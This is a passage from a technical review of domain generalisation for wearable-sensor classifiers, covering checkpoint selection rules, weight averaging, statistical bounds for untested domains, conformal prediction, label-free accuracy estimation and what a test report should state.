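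Napoli and Borin conclude that selection is a major bottleneck. That is plausible, but the oracle figures overstate what a better rule could achieve, because the checkpoint that scores best on the target out of 100 does so partly by chance. Suppose a network's target accuracy varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of one point, and nothing in the source data predicts the variation. The best of 100 independent checkpoints would then be about 2.5 points above the average. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the 100 may be equivalent to only ten independent ones, but the best of ten would still be about 1.5 points above the average.

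With three components, the gap is 2.0 points on new datasets, and chance fluctuations of this size could account for most of it. On new positions the gap is 5.6 points, and fluctuations would have to be roughly two to four points for chance alone to explain it. That is possible when the network was not trained on that position, but a better selection rule could probably recover some of the gap. Plain ERM would also improve if an oracle chose its checkpoints, so the oracle columns don't measure the value of the added components alone.

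The source-validation columns are somewhat flattering as well, since the paper ranked the combinations by their accuracy on the target.

### A more elaborate rule, fixed before the test

If the checkpoints and settings contain better networks than source validation finds, a cleverer use of the source domains might find them. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested this on images, with 64 settings for each target. The rule has two steps:

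1. Keep the 16 settings with the best pooled source validation.
2. Among these, choose the setting with the highest leave-one-domain-out score, calculated as the mean over the held-out sources minus their standard deviation.

Zaveri designed the rule on VLCS and Office-Home, knowing how every setting scored on the targets. Zaveri then fixed the rule and tested it on two other datasets, Terra Incognita, which covers four camera locations, and SVIRO, which shows the interiors of ten car models. This order matters because adjusting a selection rule after seeing target scores is, in effect, using the oracle.

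Across the 14 targets, with the two datasets weighted equally, average accuracy was 0.097 points higher with the rule than with pooled validation (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960). Accuracy rose on five targets and fell on nine, including a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location and a loss of 4.3 points for one car.

As intended, the rule found a setting for all 14 targets with a better held-out score on the source domains than the one pooled validation had picked, but only five of these settings did better on the target. When Zaveri retrained both settings with five random seeds, the better one changed from seed to seed for 11 of the 14 targets.

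The development data suggest that there was little to gain because pooled validation had already avoided most of the poor settings. Across the eight targets in VLCS and Office-Home, the settings it picked averaged 0.9 points below the best of the 64, while the median setting was 2.8 to 9.5 points below. Choosing by the leave-one-domain-out mean alone was worse, at 2.1 points below the best.

An earlier experiment in the same paper used a different rule, which averaged the mean and the minimum over the held-out sources. Under the main search method, this rule lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on PACS and 0.3 points on product reviews. Only the drop on product reviews was statistically clear. The rule also needed three trial networks per setting instead of one.

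These results call for caution with signals, but they are not conclusive. The interval includes a gain of almost one point, about half the gap that Lu and colleagues measured on activity data, so the study does not show that the two rules are equally good. Its image networks also started from a pretrained backbone and trained for only 200 steps. A small network that learns activities from random weights may depend more on its settings, in which case a good rule would help more.

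On the other hand, training the trial networks without one source domain is as serious a problem for sensors as for these images. The trial networks for SVIRO trained on eight of nine source domains, but those for Terra Incognita trained on two of three, and most sensor datasets are closer to Terra Incognita. Anyone who proposes a new rule for signals should therefore settle the rule first and then test it on datasets that played no part in its design, rather than rely only on a higher score on held-out sources.

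### Validating on a domain that differs from the training data

Another approach keeps one domain out of training and uses it only to choose the model. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) tried this in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, with a network that used hourly intensive care measurements to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They trained on hospitals in three regions of the United States, used hospitals with no recorded region as the validation domain, and tested on hospitals in the South.

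They then added a false clue, a yes-or-no value that agreed with the outcome at different rates in different domains. In the hardest version, it agreed 100%, 90% and 80% of the time in the three training regions, 50% in the validation domain and 10% in the South. This version is much like Spurious-Fourier. The table gives ERM's AUROC, where random guessing scores 50%.

| Agreement of the false clue in training | Chosen on the training regions | Chosen on the separate domain |
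|---|---|---|
| 80% to 100% | 30.5% | 67.8% |
| 60% to 80% | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| 40% to 60% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| No false clue | 87.9% | 87.1% |

Using a separate domain for validation more than doubled the score in the hardest version and made almost no difference in the others. Likewise, in Spurious-Fourier, any validation domain would reverse the choice of model if the low frequency agreed with the label less than 75% of the time there. Validation only selects among the candidates, so at least one of them must already use the right clue.

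Zhang and colleagues deliberately set the level of the false clue in the validation domain between its levels in the training and target domains, and they acknowledge that the improvement was to be expected. A designer could find such a domain only by knowing roughly what will change. Without the false clue, the comparison is not very informative, because the South did not differ enough to lower accuracy. On chest X-rays from four collections, where the shift was real, choosing the model on a separate collection gave 84.5% instead of 86.2%.

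A maker of activity recognisers might apply the method by training models on data from phones and choosing the one that performs best on data from a watch. This is sensible if the product will be used on devices that differ from the phones as much as the watch does, but it removes the watch's data from training, which is a considerable loss when there are only four or five devices.

Evidence from machine sensors is more encouraging. In *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation*, Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to tell normal operation from faults in a water chiller, air-handling units and a power network. They grouped the faults by type, location or electrical impedance and set one group aside for testing. They then held out each remaining group in turn for validation, so that the validation faults always came from a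 group absent from training. Classifiers chosen this way missed fewer of the unseen faults than those chosen with random splits.

This is leave-one-domain-out validation under another name, so the result seems to conflict with Zaveri's. Three things may explain the difference. Tan and colleagues plot only the cases where the random splits did badly, because in the others the classifiers missed almost no faults under any rule. They also averaged the predictions of the networks trained during validation. With the new splits, each network had trained without a different kind of fault, so averaging may have helped regardless of the settings chosen. Finally, the paper mentions keeping the five settings with the highest "test scores". If that means scores on the final test data, the settings were chosen partly by oracle selection, though it may be loose wording for validation scores.

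A related method, adversarial validation, trains a classifier to distinguish the training data from the target data, then validates the model on the training examples that most resemble the target. It needs target recordings, though they can be unlabelled, so it belongs to domain adaptation.

### Averaging instead of picking

If accuracy fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next, an engineer can avoid betting on one of them. Weight averaging combines K checkpoints from the same run into a single network:

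θ̄ = (1/K) Σ θ_k

Here θ_k contains all the weights of checkpoint k. Averaging smooths out changes that reflect only the last few batches, and the averaged model needs no more memory or computation at inference than a single network. Averaging works only if the checkpoints are close enough together for their weights to be compatible, as they usually are late in a single training run.

Averaging can't correct an error that all the checkpoints share. When a model is trained with ERM on Spurious-Fourier, its late checkpoints all rely on the low frequency, so their average will too. The engineer must still choose the learning rate and the point at which averaging starts.

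The evidence for weight averaging on sensor signals is indirect. ERM++ combines it with other changes to training, so its results don't show the effect of averaging alone. Those results also varied with the network and the dataset.

Tan and colleagues provide more direct evidence for averaging predictions. After validation, they either retrained one model on all the development data with the chosen settings or kept the models from the validation rounds and averaged their outputs. Both methods did about equally well on familiar faults, but averaging missed fewer unfamiliar ones in the difficult cases. Each of the averaged models had trained on less data than the retrained one, so the gain came from combining them. However, averaging requires running every model on every new reading, which matters more for a watch than for a chiller.

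An engineer could test weight averaging on its own by averaging the late checkpoints of a plain ERM run and comparing the result, on several held-out devices, with the single checkpoint chosen using source validation. This would take little extra compute.

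## What can be concluded about a domain that nobody has tested?

Whichever rule selects the model, its makers end up with scores from a few held-out domains and customers who belong to none of them. Suppose a classifier averages 72% over four held-out devices, and the four accuracies have a standard deviation of 9 points. The usual 95% confidence interval for the average over all devices of this kind is

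72 ± t s/√K = 72 ± 3.18 × 9/√4 = 72 ± 14 points

where K is the number of devices, s is the standard deviation, and t comes from Student's t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The average could plausibly lie anywhere between 58% and 86%.

Collecting more windows from the same devices would barely narrow this interval. If the devices' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 9 points and each device supplies n independent windows, the standard error of the average over K devices is √((9² + 45²/n)/K), where 45 is the standard deviation, in points, of a single right-or-wrong result at 72% accuracy. With four devices, going from 100 to 10,000 windows per device lowers the standard error only from 5.0 to 4.5 points, while going from 4 to 16 devices halves it. A researcher who pooled 4,000 windows and ignored which device each came from would calculate an interval of ±1.4 points, which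 is ten times too narrow.

A customer with one new device needs an even wider interval, because that device may be far from the average. The interval's half-width is t s √(1 + 1/K), which is 32 points with four tested devices and a standard deviation of 9 points. The table gives both intervals for this standard deviation, and the chance that a new domain scores lower than every tested one.

| Domains tested | Average over all domains | One new domain | Chance that the new domain is the worst |
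|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±14 points | ±32 points | 20% |
| 9 | ±7 points | ±22 points | 10% |
| 19 | ±4 points | ±19 points | 5% |
| 59 | ±2 points | ±18 points | 1.7% |

The interval for one new domain does not shrink below about 18 points because the devices themselves differ. Both intervals assume that accuracies follow a bell curve, which is doubtful here because 72 + 32 gives an upper end of 104%, and accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

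### The chance of a new worst case

The last column assumes only that a fixed classifier's scores on the K tested domains and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the K + 1 scores is equally likely. The scores don't have to follow a normal distribution. The new domain then has a 1/(K + 1) chance of scoring worst, so it takes 19 tested domains to bring this down to 5%. The calculation does not show how much worse the new domain could be.

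The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 domains that a tester might have drawn, and a particular set may be too easy. If the domains are independent draws, there is a 38% chance that more than one in twenty future domains will score below the worst of the 19. Reducing that chance to 5% requires testing 59 domains.

Few sensor studies test on many unseen domains. Napoli and Borin trained 410,400 times but had only six unseen datasets and four unseen positions. Training with more seeds does not add domains, as Zaveri points out in discussing five seeds on each of 14 image targets. Combining factors can also inflate the number of domains. *DAPPER* (Gong, Kim and colleagues, 2021) made 12 source domains from HHAR, the phone and watch dataset, by pairing four people with three devices, so the 12 domains include only four people's ways of walking.

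Exchangeability is most plausible for people, provided that the tester recruits them at random from the future customers. It fails if the volunteers are students and the customers are pensioners. It is doubtful for devices, because next year's phone is not a random draw from this year's models. It makes little sense for body positions, because no random process chose to test the waist, thigh and arm rather than the shin.

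We can sometimes relax the assumption that future domains are drawn in the same way as the tested ones. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) do this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* by allowing each kind of domain to be up to Γ times as common, or as rare, among future domains as among the tested ones. By their argument, the chance that a fixed classifier does worse on a new domain than on all K tested domains is at most Γ²/(K + Γ²). With 19 tested domains, this limit is 17% for Γ = 2, compared with 5% for Γ = 1. The limit doesn't apply to a position that could never have appeared in the test, however large Γ is.

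### Why leave-one-domain-out scores fit the argument only roughly

Leave-one-domain-out testing trains a separate classifier for each fold, and the one deployed is usually another, trained on all the domains. If the domains are four devices, any two folds share two of their three training devices. The four scores are therefore not independent, because an unusual device affects its own score when it is held out and the other three scores through training.

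Andrews and colleagues offer a guarantee that takes this into account. They train on r of the n domains, test on each of the others, and repeat this for every possible choice. If the domains are exchangeable, a model trained on r of them has an error on a new domain no larger than the largest observed error with a probability of at least

(n − r)/(n + 1)

With HHAR's five devices, the guaranteed probability is 67% when each model trains on one device and 17% when it trains on four, as in leave-one-domain-out testing. The true probability may be much higher than 17%, but the proof doesn't show that. A designer who wants a strong guarantee has to keep many domains out of training, which usually makes the classifier worse.

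### Drift puts the domains in order

Months are not exchangeable if a sensor is ageing. If accuracy falls by one point every month, the twentieth month is certain to be worse than the 19 tested before it, but the formula gives this a probability of 5%.

Training a classifier on early recordings and testing it on later ones measures the loss after that particular delay, for the sensors tested. To extend the result to other sensors, Andrews and colleagues suggest treating each before-and-after pair as one unit. The two halves of a pair can differ systematically, as long as the pairs are independent draws from one population.

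Odeyemi and Zhang's muscle recordings cover ten people over two days, with a separate linear classifier for each person. If an eleventh person is exchangeable with those ten, the chance that this person has the largest loss of the eleven is 1/11, or 9%. This figure applies only when the delay between recordings is similar. The Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset covers three years, but all its batches come from the same array, so it shows how only one array aged.

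### What the theory guarantees

The mathematical theory of domain generalisation also treats domains as random draws from a population. *Domain Generalization via Multidomain Discriminant Analysis* (2019) derives an upper limit on the error in a new domain that includes the term

√(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

where m is the number of source domains and δ is the accepted risk that the limit fails. For δ = 5% and a loss between 0 and 1, this term alone is 0.61 with four domains, and it takes about 600 domains to reduce it to 0.05. The corresponding term for the windows is already down to 0.02 with 1,000 windows per domain. According to the survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a related limit generally becomes looser if the same examples come from one domain instead of several.

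Such limits are pessimistic, and real errors can be far smaller. A company can recruit 600 people but cannot find 600 distinct places to wear a phone. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017), an early paper in this line, also assumes that the distribution of a domain's inputs carries information about its labelling rule. The flat, motionless phone in a trouser pocket or a waist bag is a counterexample, because its inputs don't show which labelling rule applies.

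Another approach builds the desired reliability into training. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, minimise a chosen quantile of the risk across domains. Setting the quantile to 0.9 aims for a classifier whose risk stays below some low value in 90% of domains. This is a sensible compromise between the average and the worst case, but it too assumes that source and target domains come from the same population. A 90% quantile also cannot be estimated directly from four source domains, so the program must either use the worst of the four or extrapolate from an assumed curve.

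Conformal prediction changes the output instead. The classifier returns a set of labels, such as "walking or climbing stairs", that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, adapted the method to grouped data. For activity recognition, it could work as follows:

1. Train the classifier on some people and set K others aside for calibration.
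2. Give every calibration window a score that is high when the classifier considers the correct label unlikely.
3. Give each person a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among that person's windows, and place the remaining 1/(K + 1) at infinity.
4. Find the threshold T below which a share 1 − α of the weight lies.
5. For a new person's window, return every label whose score is at most T.

The weight at infinity represents the untested person. With nine calibration people it is 10%, so a 95% threshold is infinite and the set contains every activity, which makes it always correct but useless. With 19 people the threshold becomes finite, but it equals the highest score of any calibration window, so the sets will probably still be large. An earlier method, in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018), needs at least 4/α − 1 groups, or 79 for 95% sets.

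The guarantee requires exchangeable people and exchangeable windows within each person. The second condition is reasonable for a window picked at random from a recording, but not for one from the last hour of a shift, when the strap has slipped. The 95% is also an average over people, so the prediction sets could contain the true label 99% of the time for most wearers and 60% of the time for a few. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the approach to new groups that have already supplied some observations, which would suit a wearer who labels a few windows during set-up.

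### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled recordings

Once customers use the device, unlabelled recordings arrive from the new domain, but these alone are not enough to determine the classifier's accuracy there. For example, suppose that sitting and standing are equally common in training, and that the phone lies flat in 95% of sitting windows and 40% of standing windows. A classifier that labels flat phones "sitting" and all others "standing" is right 77.5% of the time. A new customer's phone lies flat in 45.5% of windows.

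| Assumption about the new customer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label shift: the customer sits only 10% of the time | 63.5% |
| Covariate shift: each orientation has the same label probabilities as in training | 82.3% |
| No restriction: the phone may be in a waist bag | Anything from 0% to 100% |

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without further assumptions, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in the target domain is identifiable only if the source distribution and the target inputs together determine the target P(Y|X). No method of estimating accuracy can therefore work for every kind of shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that collecting more unlabelled recordings doesn't change this.

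Under covariate shift, an engineer can reweight the labelled source windows to resemble the target. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, obtain the weights from a classifier that distinguishes source from target. With equal numbers of source and target windows, the weight is P(target|x)/P(source|x). A source window with a 99% probability of coming from the target counts as much as 9,801 windows with a probability of 1%. Since a simple classifier can tell two body positions apart with about 96% accuracy, a few windows could dominate the estimate of target error. They reduce this problem by calculating the weights from adapted features, in which the domains overlap more.

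Other estimates use the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen label. The simplest is the average confidence. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, explain that this average tends to be too high after a shift because networks often remain confident when they are wrong.

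Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), estimates a classifier's accuracy as the share of windows whose confidence exceeds a threshold. If the classifier is 90% accurate on source validation data, ATC sets the threshold so that 90% of those windows exceed it. If only 75% of the new customer's windows exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy for that customer is 75%. On image and language data, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. However, ATC assumes that confidence and errors are related in the same way in the new domain as in the source data.

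Zang and colleagues compare the detector's outputs with the class frequencies in training, a method that did better than the alternatives on measured radar data. This method would be risky for activity recognition. If sitting made up half the training data but a customer sits 80% of the time, a perfect classifier would appear to be wrong about 30% of the time.

### Tests of these estimates on wearable sensors

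Gong and colleagues tracked how accuracy changed while a network adapted to a new user, using two activity datasets (one of them HHAR), a stress dataset and a speech dataset. Estimates of the change were off by an average of 25 points when based on the network's average confidence, and by 20 when based on its accuracy on source data. Their own estimator, trained on simulated adaptations of the source data, was off by 7. It predicts only the change, so a designer would still not know the accuracy before adaptation.

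In *REFIT*, Tang (2026) tested ATC when people wore a sensor on the other side of the body or re-attached it. ATC's estimates were off by about 22 points on average. Tang then tried the 48 ways of reordering and reversing the sensor's axes, chose the one whose means and covariances best matched the training data, and recalculated the network's normalisation. ATC's average error fell to 7 points for sensors worn on the other side and 9 points for re-attached sensors.

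Changing the axes cannot turn a shin recording into a waist recording, and when the sensor had moved to another body location, the corrected accuracy estimates stayed low, as they should. Tang considered a rule that accepts the correction if the estimate is within 10 points of the accuracy on training users. It kept 85% of the successful corrections and rejected 95% of the others. Mean accuracy was 83% in the accepted cases and 28% in the rejected ones. Tang calls this analysis exploratory, and about four fifths of the shifts were to another body location, where failures are probably easiest to spot. Still, this is the most useful result here for a maker of wearables, because a watch can prompt its owner to put it back on properly when the rule rejects a correction.

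### Does ID accuracy predict OOD accuracy?

For images it often does. If we convert each accuracy p to Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the normal distribution function, different networks tested on the same shift tend to lie near a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

With a = 0.8 and b = −0.5, for example, a network with 90% ID accuracy would reach 70% out of distribution, and one with 95% would reach 79%. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that whenever this line exists, the rate at which two networks give the same answer also follows a line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an engineer with several networks can use it to estimate a and b. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) reports that both lines fit much better after test-time adaptation.

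We don't yet know whether sensor classifiers follow such a line. *TS-OOD* (2025) found that, for some methods on time series, ID accuracy correlates strongly with the ability to detect unfamiliar classes, but that is a different skill from classifying familiar activities on a new device. In Platte and colleagues' mine experiment, random-split scores hardly predicted the ranking on new phones, but leakage had distorted those scores. On the artificial signals in WOODS, the relation reverses because the best clue in the source domains fails in the target domain.

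Napoli and Borin's training runs would allow a much better test. Their networks' source accuracy could be plotted against target accuracy separately for each unseen dataset and position, to show where the relationship is linear and whether the slope is similar across targets.

### Monitoring after deployment

A monitor can compare incoming windows with the training data and raise an alarm when they differ. The difference may be harmless, since a customer who takes up cycling changes the signal's statistics even if the classifier recognises cycling perfectly. The classifier can also fail without triggering an alarm, as in the example of the phone in the waist bag.

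The best monitor also depends on what has changed. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (2025) compared several monitors on activity data. For an unseen activity, the best method was to measure how badly a network reconstructed the window. For an unseen person, it was to run the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and measure how much its answers varied. For an unseen dataset, it was to measure the distance from the training data. A good classifier does not guarantee a good monitor. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) describes users for whom the network classified imagined movements very well but detected unfamiliar signals worse than chance.

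A small labelled sample from the new device gives a more reliable estimate of the classifier's accuracy on it than tests on other devices do. At 72% accuracy, 100 independent labelled windows give an estimate to within about 9 points, compared with 32 points from tests on four other devices. The windows should come from different days and activities.

Labels also help to explain a loss of performance. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the loss into three parts: more familiar inputs of the kind that were already difficult, changed labels for familiar inputs, and poor performance on unfamiliar inputs. A designer would respond to the first by reweighting the training data, to the second by adding a sensor or labels from the target domain, and to the third by recording the missing movements. They tested the method on census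 data and satellite images. On sensor data, the method may work poorly when two domains have few similar windows, as with the shin and the waist.

### What a test report should state

An average score across domains leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know. A report should give the score for each domain, identify the worst one, and state how many independent domains the test included. It should also list the kinds of change that the test did not cover.

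For the small convolutional network that Napoli and colleagues tested on phone recordings, such a report would give the average score of 72.2% and the worst score of 63.3%, on KU-HAR. It would add that the six domains come from five collections, because two share the same volunteers. If the next collection were exchangeable with those five, it would have about a one in six chance of being the hardest yet. The phones were at the waist, on the thigh or in a pocket, so the report would list the shin and the upper arm as untested. It would also list years of sensor ageing as untested.
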